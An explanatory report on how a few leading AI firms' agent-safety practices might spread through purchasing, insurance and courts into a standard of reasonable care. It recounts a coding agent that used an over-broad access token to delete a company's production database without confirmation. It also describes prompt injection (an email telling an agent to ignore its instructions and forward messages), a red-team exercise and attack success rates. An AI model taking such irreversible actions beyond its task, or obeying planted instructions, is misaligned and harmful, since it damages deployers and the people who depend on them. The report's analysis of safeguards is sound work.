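# How a small group of leading firms shapes what counts as adequate AI agent safety

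## The claim and the terms it uses

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal in ordinary language, plans, and acts through software tools with little or no human approval of each step. When a customer wants a refund, an agent can look up the order, approve the refund and send the money, whereas a chatbot might draft a reply. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build most of the models that agents run on and were the first to publish how they test, restrict and monitor agents. Writers on AI liability and insurance have since put forward parts of a larger claim that these leading firms' practices will spread through purchasing requirements, supplier terms and insurance until courts and regulators treat them as the measure of reasonable care.

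Definitions of an agent vary, as do the products called agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and required each to have four properties. The system had to make consequential decisions without constant input from its user. It had to break a broad goal into steps, which in practice meant making at least three calls to software tools without step-by-step instructions. It needed write access to a computer, so that it could change things, and it had to handle vague instructions across a range of related tasks. The systems that qualified still differ in autonomy. On the Index's five-level scale, the user directs everything at level 1 and only watches at level 5. A business may configure an agent by hand, at level 1 or 2, and then let it run at levels 3 to 5 whenever an email arrives.

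### From the model provider to the person harmed

The chain has four parties. A model provider trains a general AI model and sells access to it. An agent maker builds a product on that model. A deployer uses the agent in its own business. The last party is the person harmed, who may have no contract with any of the others.

An accident in April 2026 involved all four. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the agent encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task and deleted the company's production database in nine seconds without asking for confirmation (Farrant, *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, 2026). The outage lasted more than 30 hours. TechRound reported that when drivers arrived to collect their cars, staff could not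 match them with a booking. Anthropic was the model provider, the company behind Cursor was the agent maker, PocketOS was the deployer, and the rental businesses and their customers were the people harmed.

A fifth company, the cloud supplier Railway, hosted the database. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account by Abdelwahab, explains how the deletion happened. The agent found an access token on the user's machine that opened the whole Railway account, far more than the task needed, and used it to send a deletion command. Railway's web dashboard held such deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the programming interface that the agent used carried them out at once. Railway recovered the data and then added the same delay to the interface. Different training of the model, a confirmation step in the agent, a narrower token or a delay at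 the host might therefore have prevented the outage. Different companies controlled these precautions, and it is hard to say whose omission was careless without knowing what companies in each position normally do.

Control is split similarly elsewhere in the market. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to build their own agents, runs on OpenAI's models, and HubSpot's customers configure the agents. Those customers cannot inspect the model, and HubSpot cannot foresee every use of the agents they build. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a diffusion of accountability, in which no single company is clearly responsible. OpenAI, by contrast, makes both ChatGPT Agent and its underlying model, so it can coordinate safeguards across the two.

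### How concentrated the top of the chain is

*2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together account for 88% of enterprise use of large language models through programming interfaces. Current agents run on this kind of model. The estimate is based on a survey of about 500 US decision-makers and a model of the market. Tully, Redfern and their colleagues work for Menlo Ventures, which Dataconomy describes as a major investor in Anthropic, the company their estimate ranks first.

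Other surveys give a different order. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from another venture capital firm, puts OpenAI ahead with about 56% of spending. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* gives the shares that the 100 chief information officers in the a16z survey expected for 2026. The lowest combined figure comes from Langfuse's *State of LLMs September 2025* (2025), which uses one software vendor's usage data.

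| Estimate | Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues | Enterprise spending, 2025 | 27% | 40% | 21% | 88% |
| EMARKETER | Enterprise share expected for 2026 | 53% | 18% | 18% | 89% |
| Langfuse | Usage in the vendor's data, September 2025 | 55.3% | 7.3% | 13.1% | 75.7% |

For enterprise spending, "over 80 per cent" is a fair summary, even though the surveys differ on which provider leads. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring agents, also puts three providers at over 80% of deployments. The source it cites for that figure also gives a growth rate close to Menlo's, so this may be the same estimate. The concentration may not last, since the share of all other providers in the Langfuse data rose from 10% to 24% in a year. The dependence is clearer among finished agents. Nearly all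 of the 30 in the Index rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, and apart from those three companies, only Chinese developers run their own models.

Concentration gives the three providers reach, since a change in one provider's terms affects every agent maker that builds on its model. It does not prove that the three behave alike, and it does not extend to AI applications, where Tully and colleagues estimate that startups took 63% of the market in 2025. Many customers also buy from more than one provider. In a March 2026 survey summarised in SaaStr's *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now?*, 56% of enterprises used OpenAI's models, 48% Claude and 40% Gemini. A company that uses several providers must satisfy each one's terms, but it can also move work away from a provider whose terms it dislikes.

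### The four premises

The claim about the leading firms rests on four premises:

1. The leading firms' practices are alike enough to form one norm.
2. Buyers, suppliers' terms and insurers make other companies adopt that norm.
3. Courts and regulators then treat it as reasonable care.
4. Care of that kind is adequate.

Published work already contains versions of the middle steps. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that industry standards are emerging around risk analysis, third-party auditing and red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), "creating a baseline for other companies to follow". *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), a PYMNTS article, summarises a warning from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz that a company whose precautions are considered reasonable now could be found negligent later, when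 industry standards are more settled. Trout and colleagues think insurers could speed this up by asking their customers to meet a common standard. Three of them, including the lead author, disclose in their report that they work for a company that owns one of the candidate standards.

The first three premises are factual or legal, and anyone can in principle test them by reading safety documents, contracts, insurance policies and court rulings. The fourth is a value judgement, because it depends on how much risk people ought to bear for the sake of what agents can do.

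Some of the premises can also be true while others are false. A court could adopt the leading firms' published practices as its measure before the market had spread them, so the third premise would hold without the second. It would be more troubling if the third premise were true and the fourth false, because companies could then defend themselves in court by pointing to precautions that leave avoidable harm in place.

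### Custom, standards and the standard of care

People use "standard" to mean several different things, and confusing them makes the argument go wrong. Suppose most makers of table lamps test the cord for overheating before they sell a lamp. This is a common practice, which lawyers call custom. A maker that skips the test can still sell its lamps.

Then shops begin to refuse lamps from makers that cannot show a test result. No law has changed, but makers must now run the test to stay in business, so it has become a de facto standard. Next, an engineering body writes the test down, specifying how long to run the lamp and how hot the cord may get. This document is a written technical standard, and an outside laboratory can certify lamps against it. Finally, a lamp sets fire to a house and the owner sues. The court concludes that a reasonably careful maker would have run the test. The test is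 now part of the legal standard of care, the level of caution below which a person who causes harm is liable.

Electrical testing actually developed in a slightly different order. According to Trout and colleagues, property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, the laboratory wrote standards and certified products, and its mark became a test of insurability and a condition for retailers. Legally binding codes and court decisions referred to the standards later. So a written standard can exist before most of the trade follows it. AIUC-1, a certifiable standard for AI agents, appeared in 2025, but its publication doesn't show how many agent makers meet it. The last step is also uncertain, because courts treat custom as evidence of reasonable care but can still find that a whole trade took too little care.

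### Negligence

Reasonable care matters most in negligence law, where a claimant must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Duty means that the defendant owed the claimant reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a general duty towards everyone whom an activity foreseeably puts at risk of injury or property damage, with more limited duties for other kinds of harm. Breach means that the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care. Causation links the breach to the harm, and damage is a loss for which the law allows compensation. A driver whose booking vanished in the PocketOS outage would struggle to prove several of these. A missed rental is not an injury, nor is it obviously property damage, and the driver would have to trace it back through a car rental firm, a software company, a cloud host, an agent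 maker and a model provider.

The third premise concerns only breach, so it has little bearing where liability is strict, meaning that a defendant pays even if it took all due care. Van der Merwe and colleagues think strict liability is conceivable for some frontier AI development, though courts are reluctant to extend it. The companies in the chain can agree among themselves who pays, but PYMNTS quotes Frankfurt Kurnit's warning that such agreements do not bind consumers or regulators. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who built, altered or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm on its own.

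### What would count as evidence

Finding the same controls, at similar strength, for the same kinds of action in every leading firm's documents and products would support the first premise. Shared vocabulary is weaker evidence, because two firms can both endorse human oversight while one asks the user before every file edit and the other only before a payment. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes ten principles for managing agent risk, from least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task needs) to human oversight, which suggests some agreement on aims. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that the agent ecosystem generally lacks standardised safety practices. That finding weighs more against the second premise than the first, because it covers the whole ecosystem and the first premise concerns only the leading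 firms. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries in their Index, which leaves open what the companies do in private.

The second premise is about cause. Two companies may have adopted the same safeguard independently, so useful evidence would show that a contract clause, purchasing questionnaire or insurance condition named the practice and that a company then changed its conduct to comply. Railway's new 48-hour delay would not qualify, because the company added it after an accident on its own platform and copied the rule from its own dashboard. Purchasing requirements can also fail to cover some tools. Tully and colleagues attribute 27% of spending on AI applications to products that enter companies through individual users, who may be using them daily before a purchasing department sends a questionnaire.

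The best evidence for the third premise would be a judgment that measured a defendant against the leading firms' practices. A statute or a regulator's guidance that did so would also count. Judgments may be slow to come. van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models in 2024, and note that most viable claims settle before judgment. If courts used some other measure, that would be evidence against the premise. Trout and colleagues expect US courts to look to the AI risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government body. Whether that supports the premise depends on how much the framework reflects what the leading firms already do. Some scholars want courts to examine the agent's design directly. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a test of whether the developer built in features such as gates that check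 an action against the user's constraints, and *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that the availability of safety logs and risk assessments creates a duty to act on them. These proposals count against the premise only if courts adopt them.

Assessing the fourth premise requires evidence on whether companies that follow the common practice suffer fewer and smaller losses than those that do not, and whether further precautions would cost more than the harm they prevent. An accident at a company that did everything customary would count against the premise, especially if an inexpensive precaution was missing. The delay at Railway looks inexpensive, since the dashboard already had it, but one supplier's gap is weak evidence about a trade. People could agree on all of these figures and still disagree about the premise, because someone has to decide how much disruption car renters should put up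 with so that software companies can work faster. The renters are not party to any of the contracts.

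## What the leading firms do to make agents safe, and whether others copy them

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have all published advice on keeping agents safe, and their recommendations overlap heavily. The main ones are limited access, isolated execution, human approval of serious actions, tests against malicious instructions, logs, a way to stop the agent and published safety reports. The firms differ in when each safeguard applies and how strict it is, so the overlap supports the first premise less than it seems to.

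In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, asked companies how to secure agents. All four firms and some smaller agent makers answered, and their responses are some of the best material for a comparison.

### Permissions and isolation

Narrow permissions, or least privilege, limit the damage from a mistake or an attack. The token in the PocketOS accident was too broad to do this. In its answer to NIST, Anthropic (2026) also applies the idea within individual tools: an agent that reads email may not need to read all of it, and an agent that makes payments may need to pay only a few recipients. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, users of the company's apps can set each action to run freely, wait for approval or never run.

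OpenAI's 2023 paper on governing agentic systems proposed prohibiting some actions and requiring fresh authorisation from a person for others. Google wants an agent's permissions to change as it works, to match the current task and what the user wants at that moment. An agent with a fixed list of permitted tools could therefore satisfy OpenAI's proposal and still fall short of Google's. Microsoft emphasises giving each agent an identity, which makes impersonation and misuse of permissions harder, and controlling what the agent reads from and writes to its memory. The firms do not specify how narrow an agent's permissions must be. Anthropic calls this a design choice, since an agent that handles whatever its user asks needs wider access than one with a single job.

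Isolation limits what an agent can do even when the model makes a bad decision. The agent runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can access only certain files and network addresses. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the sandbox for Codex, the company's coding agent. On a user's own computer, the operating system typically confines Codex to the folder it is working in, and network access is off by default.

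Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three designs. In the web app, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers, in a container whose files last only for the session. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, runs on the user's machine in a sandbox much like the one in Codex. It can read files and write inside the project folder, but has no network access by default. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that sees only the folders the user has shared. Anthropic chose this stricter barrier because it does not expect office workers to judge technical commands. In its answer to NIST, Google suggested adding hardware protection, with processors that keep data encrypted while the agent works on it.

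One company therefore has three kinds of isolation for three kinds of user. A rule that agents should run in isolation would not specify which kind another maker should build.

### Human approval

OpenAI's early browser agent, Operator, asked the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex asks before it leaves its sandbox, uses the network or runs a command outside a trusted set. Claude Code was stricter at first and asked before every file change, command and network connection.

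Approval only works if people read what they are approving. Anthropic found that users accepted about 93% of Claude Code's requests, and that the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. The 93% alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless. Anthropic responded first with the sandbox, which cut requests by 84%, and later with a mode that approves safer actions automatically. It reports that this mode catches about 83% of cases where the agent oversteps. Claude Code also has a planning mode, in which the user reviews the whole plan before the agent changes anything.

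OpenAI has made a similar change in Codex, where a model separate from the one doing the work can decide whether a risky action should go ahead. OpenAI separates the two because a model under pressure to finish a task may treat an approval step as an obstacle. Microsoft told NIST that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person, and gave the automated approvals in its Copilot Studio as an example.

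The leading firms' practice is changing while other firms are supposed to be copying it. An agent maker that asked users to approve every command, as Claude Code did at first, would be relying on a safeguard that Anthropic now considers fallible. Anthropic still recommends approval of single actions as a backstop, and its data suggest that people keep supervising after they stop approving each action. Experienced users use automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often.

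Safety practices can differ more between one firm's products than between firms. Staufer and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent asks the user for approval before a checkout, but businesses that build agents with OpenAI's AgentKit, Google's Gemini Enterprise or Microsoft's Copilot Studio can let them run without any human involvement. OpenAI's approval practice therefore varies by product, and an agent maker that wanted to copy it would have to choose which product's practice to use.

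### Malicious instructions hidden in content

An agent reads web pages, emails and documents as it works, and an attacker can hide instructions in them, which security researchers call prompt injection. Anthropic's example is an email that tells the agent to ignore its instructions and forward the user's last ten messages to a stranger. The agent can't reliably distinguish legitimate content from instructions planted in it, and every tool it can use gives the attacker another way in.

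Anthropic trains Claude to recognise planted instructions and has outside testers attack its systems. It also runs classifiers, separate programs that look for signs of an attack in the model's inputs, outputs and internal activity. These defences help little when the user supplies the malicious instructions. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting such instructions into Claude Code, which nearly always carried them out. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access could have stopped the attack.

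Test results also depend on how persistent the attacker is. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. With 100 attempts and the chance to adapt, the figure rose to between 5% and 6%. A company that published only the first figure would look about fifty times safer than one that published only the second, even if both used the same model. No rigorous standard test exists to prevent this. Anthropic writes that companies use their own methods and that "none are independently verified".

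Microsoft argued to NIST that evaluators should put agents through open-ended scenarios. Researchers at Google DeepMind have catalogued traps for agents, including some aimed at the human supervisor, such as a harmless-looking summary that a tired reviewer will approve. The firms share a little of their testing. Anthropic released Petri, a tool that automatically looks for behaviour such as power-seeking, and used it in a joint exercise with OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute has also used it. However, Petri mainly tests the model's own behaviour, and a good result is weak evidence of how well a finished agent resists hidden instructions.

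### Logging and stopping

Logs let people work out afterwards what an agent did and why. Google recommends recording an agent's inputs, tool use, outputs and, where possible, intermediate reasoning. It also warns that the logs themselves need protection because they may contain sensitive data. OpenAI's 2023 paper proposed a ledger of actions that users could inspect. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) says that security teams need records that explain an agent's behaviour.

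OpenAI both records and reviews what its own staff's coding agents do. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a model reads each session after it ends, including the agent's internal reasoning, and passes suspicious cases to people. This can reveal a pattern of misconduct, but it comes too late to stop the actions involved.

One safeguard can also interfere with another. Business customers asked Anthropic why their security software couldn't monitor Cowork. The virtual machine containing the agent also kept the security software out. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards but cannot watch the agent live. A company that copied Cowork's isolation would therefore lose some of the monitoring that a careful customer might expect.

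OpenAI argued in its 2023 paper that an agent should be unable to block a user's attempt to shut it down. Claude Code lets the user interrupt and redirect the agent without abandoning the task. Google Cloud recommends grouping an agent's actions so that a person can undo them together. Being able to undo actions probably matters more when agents act quickly. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to notice the problem and stop the agent.

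### Safety reports

The model providers publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, its risks and the company's tests. A card for a model doesn't cover the tools, permissions and memory that turn the model into an agent. Staufer and colleagues name four products with a card for the agent itself: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A case study in the same paper lists only two. None of the four is a Microsoft product, although Staufer and colleagues found Microsoft's safety reporting among the most thorough.

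Publishing a report also doesn't make a company's agents safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or reveals whether a company softened or withheld bad results. The paper proposes giving auditors access to confidential records. Some of its many contributors work for organisations that sell or carry out such assessments, but the point about missing detail doesn't depend on the proposal.

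### Company safety policies

The leading firms have also written safety policies, which are older than most of their agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy that September. OpenAI's paper on agents appeared that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), updated in December 2025, lists twelve companies that have published one.

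All twelve policies describe safeguards on the use of the model, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. Eleven cover protecting the model from theft. Nine set capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards, and nine give conditions for halting a release. Only seven commit to drawing out the model's full abilities in testing, without which a company could fail to notice that its model had crossed a threshold. In August 2024, METR had found thresholds in every policy it studied. The policies of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have none, so some companies adopted the idea of a safety policy without one of its central parts.

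Even the policies with thresholds set them differently, so a model could cross one company's threshold without crossing another's. For biological weapons, OpenAI's "High" threshold covers a model that gives novices meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Google's threshold is based on extra harm compared with a world without generative AI. Microsoft's "High" level includes models that help someone with a science or engineering education develop a known threat, or help an expert develop a new one.

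Little in these policies is about agents. Most cover threats from biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some also cover dangers from a model acting on its own. Magic, a coding company, lists models that copy themselves across servers, and Google DeepMind has thresholds for misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. But METR's nine common elements do not include narrow permissions, confirmation before deleting data or a way to stop an agent. PocketOS would still have lost its database even if Anthropic had kept every promise in its policy.

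The policies have changed since METR's comparison, which used version 2.2 of Anthropic's. Anthropic's current policy includes risk reports, executive approval and, in some cases, outside review, according to *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026). California and the European Union have also begun to require some of what companies used to promise voluntarily. Most advice on agents has appeared in documents separate from these policies. In August 2025, Anthropic published *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* in the hope of helping to establish standards, so it does want other companies to follow, but this doesn't show whether they have.

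### Why organisations become alike

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three ways organisations come to resemble each other. The first is compulsion, by law or by a more powerful organisation they depend on. For example, a model provider could refuse access to its model unless agent makers added an approval step. The second is imitation, when an organisation that is unsure what works copies one that seems successful. The third is shared professional training, which leads people to bring the same habits to different employers. DiMaggio and Powell stressed that organisations can become alike without becoming better at their work.

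A fourth possibility is that firms arrived at the same safeguards independently, for example by learning them from the same textbooks. The norm might then look just as it would if the leading firms had shaped it, even though they had little to do with it. In that case, a provider could change its own practice without changing what counts as normal.

Dates help to separate the explanations because a company can't copy a practice that doesn't exist yet, but a company that adopts a practice second may not have copied it. Shared wording is good evidence of copying when it is unusual, such as an odd name for a threshold or the same error in two documents. Citations show what the writers had read. If a company was forced to adopt a practice, there should be evidence of that in its contracts.

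The sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code are a small test case for whether leading firms copy each other. On Apple computers, both use Seatbelt, an isolation tool built into the operating system. On Linux, where engineers have several tools to choose from, Anthropic used bubblewrap, while Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, found that Codex combined Landlock and seccomp. The firms matched only where there was an obvious choice. That looks more like two teams with similar training than one team copying the other's design, though either could have borrowed the general idea.

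The answers to NIST also point towards shared training. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists the frameworks that companies and other organisations cited, including NIST's catalogue of security controls, its guidance on "zero trust" networks (which give no user or device automatic access), and an international standard for managing AI. The most common requests included least privilege, which security engineers have taught since the 1970s, monitoring with a way to reverse actions, and human oversight that varies with the risk. NIST's own summary of the answers, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), reports wide agreement that established security principles still apply but need adapting for agents.

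These citations are weaker evidence than they look, because anyone writing to NIST has a reason to cite NIST. NIST's questions also influenced the answers. For instance, it asked how to constrain an agent's access to its environment, which is hard to answer without mentioning permissions or sandboxes.

Independent discovery probably explains some of the rest. Perplexity, which makes the browser agent Comet, sent its answer on 9 March 2026, the same day as Anthropic. Both companies warned that users stop reading approval requests, and neither could have taken the point from the other's answer. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the published version of Perplexity's answer, draws on the company's experience of running agents for millions of users. Perplexity could have seen the problem in its own data, though it could also have read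 about it elsewhere. Anthropic noticed the problem within weeks of releasing Claude Code.

All four leading firms also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body where they can agree on practices directly. The Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) cites work by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Membership would help to explain similarity among the members, but it is less useful for explaining what companies outside the Forum do.

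The clearest case of others adopting a leading firm's work is the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to outside tools and data. Anthropic created it and later gave it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts shared software projects. By the end of 2025, 20 of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied supported it. Agent makers had a commercial reason to adopt the protocol, because it lets their products work with tools that other companies have already built. The protocol can also carry some safety information, such as a toolmaker's label that an action is destructive, but it doesn't require an agent to stop and ask before taking an action with that label.

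### The Singapore Consensus

The most direct published finding that agent makers are becoming alike comes from the 2026 Singapore Consensus, in its companion report on managing agent risk. The report compares government advice with the practices of developers in several countries, under ten principles. It concludes that the leading AI companies and major platforms have "independently implemented similar controls". If that is right, it supports the first premise but weakens the idea that practices spread from a few leaders.

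The report has better evidence that the organisations' principles are similar than that they arrived at them independently. The contributors looked for cases in which several organisations had adopted or recommended the same principle, and treated these as signs of convergence. They did not set out to establish who published first or who had read whose work. They also chose the cases to illustrate each principle, which helps to find resemblances but is a poor way to measure how common they are. The report describes its findings as exploratory.

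Some of the report's examples involve companies working together. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly used Petri, and Alibaba, Cisco and Okta co-wrote a scheme for authorising agents. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft contributed to the report, and a representative of the Frontier Model Forum sat on its steering committee. The report therefore draws on first-hand knowledge of what the firms do, but people from the leading firms also helped to decide what counts as leading practice.

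The pattern of agreement across the ten principles may be more informative than the word "independently". The contributors found the strongest agreement at the design stage, which includes narrow permissions and isolation, and much less on systems in which several agents work together. Computer security already had mature methods for the areas of strongest agreement. If other companies were mainly copying the leading firms, we might expect newer practices to have spread too, such as Anthropic's limits on how many agents can work together. But those practices have had less time to spread, so the pattern is only modest evidence that the agreement comes from shared training.

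### What other agent makers disclose

The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, is a better guide to companies outside the leading group. They began with 95 candidates and kept 30 agents: twelve chat products, five browser agents and thirteen platforms for business agents. Each had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills, suited to general tasks and important by some measure, such as heavy search traffic or a developer worth at least $1 billion. The researchers recorded 45 facts about each agent from public sources and asked the companies for corrections, but only four companies gave substantive comments.

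| Safeguard | Agents with public documentation, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Detailed record of the agent's actions | 10 |
| Sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Built-in limits on tools in consumer products | 8 |
| Defences against hidden instructions in consumer products | 7 |
| Safety report on the agent itself | 4 |
| Testing by an outside organisation | 3 |

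These figures count only what companies had documented, and the researchers did not test the agents. The researchers also left out products that only write code, and coding tools are among the most likely to have a sandbox. Still, four agents that can act on their own, including IBM's watsonx and HubSpot's Breeze, had no documented way to stop them. Some business platforms let a customer stop all agents at once but not individually.

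The sample includes the leading firms' own products, so the table overstates what everyone else does. All four safety reports on agents come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The three agents with documented outside testing are Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. By the end of 2025, no other company in the sample had visibly adopted either practice. Perplexity's Comet had the highest level of autonomy in the Index, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of it and no documented sandbox. Perplexity had, however, published research on defending against hidden instructions.

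*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), an earlier survey, similarly found that developers said plenty about what their agents could do but little about safety. The two surveys used different criteria for choosing agents, so comparing them cannot show whether disclosure has improved.

Anthropic's own account suggests that safety practices spread slowly. It told NIST that companies connecting agents to users' accounts and data have no shared baseline for what is secure enough, and it asked the government to spread practices that companies would otherwise rediscover "one costly lesson at a time". Anthropic had a reason to stress the problem because it was asking for help, but it probably would not have written this if it thought other firms were already copying it.

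Agent makers outside the leading group do share some practices. Twenty-five of the 30 agents in the Index had at least one documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, both of which cover how a company protects data. Only half referred to any AI safety framework. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are older than modern AI agents, and neither came from an AI company. They also do little to address harmful mistakes by an agent, such as deleting the wrong database. But business customers know these standards and often ask for them before buying.

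## What buyers require of companies that sell agents

A large customer can get a supplier to change how it works even when no law requires it to. Suppose a bank will buy payroll software only from a company that regularly checks which employees can see customers' data. A seller starts doing these checks to win the contract. Keeping a separate procedure for the bank would be awkward, so the seller adopts the checks for all its customers. It then asks the company that hosts its software to do the same, because a leak there would be just as damaging. The host adopts the checks too, though it has never dealt with the bank.

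The process can also stop at any point. The seller may decide it can do without the bank, or it may build a special version for the bank and change nothing for its other customers. A host much larger than the seller may ignore the seller's request. Special versions and unequal bargaining power are both likely with agents, because software is easy to configure for each customer and most agent makers are much smaller than the model providers they depend on.

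### How ISO 9000 and SOC 2 spread

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 9000, a series of standards for managing quality, in 1987. A company that wants a certificate writes down its procedures, keeps records and lets an outside auditor check that it follows them. The auditor does not judge whether the company's products are good. By December 2003, more than 560,000 sites in 152 countries had certificates.

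A popular explanation was that the standard spread through supply chains. European firms were the first to seek certificates in large numbers, and they required their suppliers, including those abroad, to get them too. Other firms in the suppliers' countries then followed, even if they sold nothing to Europe. Charles Corbett tested this explanation in *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains*, using a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries. He identified four conditions that must all hold for the evidence to support it. The results were consistent with part of the spread running from customers to suppliers, so exporters may have adopted management practices from the countries they sold to. Imitation and shared training, the other routes that DiMaggio and Powell described, could also have contributed.

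Committees of national standards bodies, rather than the most successful manufacturers, wrote ISO 9000. The committees drew heavily on a British standard that had grown out of the quality rules defence ministries imposed on their suppliers, so the norm originated partly with buyers.

SOC 2 spread among software companies in much the same way. It is an independent accountant's report on how a company protects its customers' data. A Type 1 report covers the design of the company's controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, which business customers usually prefer, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months.

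No US law requires a software company to have a SOC 2 report. Customers ask for one because they would otherwise have to examine every supplier themselves, often with a security questionnaire that can have hundreds of questions. A seller can answer many of those questions by sending every customer the same report. The report's criteria also cover how a company manages risks from its own suppliers, which gives the company a reason to ask them for reports too. Regulators expect banks and hospitals to check their suppliers, but don't insist on SOC 2.

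The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, whose members earn fees from the audits, wrote this norm, so it too came from outside the leading software companies. Both cases support the idea that purchasing can turn a practice into a de facto standard, but they provide little evidence that market leaders choose which practice spreads.

ISO 9000 and SOC 2 also let companies decide much for themselves. A SOC 2 auditor tests each company's own controls against broad criteria, so two sellers with clean reports can have quite different controls. A report could easily omit a precaution as specific as asking the user before an agent deletes a database. This may partly explain why compliance standards are more common than AI safety frameworks among the agents in the AI Agent Index. Buyers seem to have made agent makers adopt the older security norms, but not yet norms about agents. AIUC-1,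 the certificate for agents, is an attempt to fill that gap.

### Advice to buyers

Private buyers rarely publish the questionnaires they send or the answers they receive, so much of the public material is advice. The Open Contracting Partnership, a nonprofit that works on government purchasing, offers public buyers a short guide, *Best practices in AI procurement*. The guide recommends a paid trial before full use, results from real settings instead of controlled tests, and short contracts that are easy to leave. It also tells buyers to "insist on human oversight" and to use AI to help workers, not to replace their judgement.

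The guide does not mention agents, and its advice on oversight is hard to apply to them. An agent that never replaced a worker's judgement would have to ask for approval at every step, which would remove most of the reason to buy it. A buyer could satisfy the advice by having an official either approve every payment or read a log each Friday. The leading firms' approval rules show that they also disagree about how much oversight is enough, so a careful buyer can't tell from the guide what to accept.

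The partnership's page on *Contract clauses* lists model terms from the European Union, the Australian government and the GovAI Coalition, among others. For products sold off the shelf, it suggests comparing the seller's standard terms with what the buyer needs. It also warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail. This is sensible advice for a small town with one purchasing officer, but it makes the seller's terms the starting point, which gives the seller more influence than the buyer over what counts as normal. A published model clause also doesn't show that any buyer has used it, or that a seller changed an agent because of it.

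### The US government's contract terms

The US government has gone beyond advice. In 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, issued memorandum M-25-22, which told agencies to include certain terms in their AI contracts, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). In December 2025 the office added guidance on what AI contractors must document and disclose. That guidance followed an executive order against buying models with "ideological biases", so it was not mainly about accidents caused by agents.

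The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies use to buy commercial products. In March 2026 it published a first draft of its contract terms for AI, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The draft covered AI systems in general, but one paragraph applied to systems that use "agentic processes". Those systems would have to summarise their intermediate steps, list the models they had used and why, and identify their sources. The table compares the draft with the practices the leading firms recommend.

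| Leading firms' practice | Closest term in GSA's March 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| Logs | Summaries of intermediate steps, choices of model and sources |
| Human approval | A means of human oversight and intervention, but no list of actions that need approval |
| A way to stop the agent | A right for the government to suspend use of the system |
| Safety reports | System cards or equivalent documents on request |
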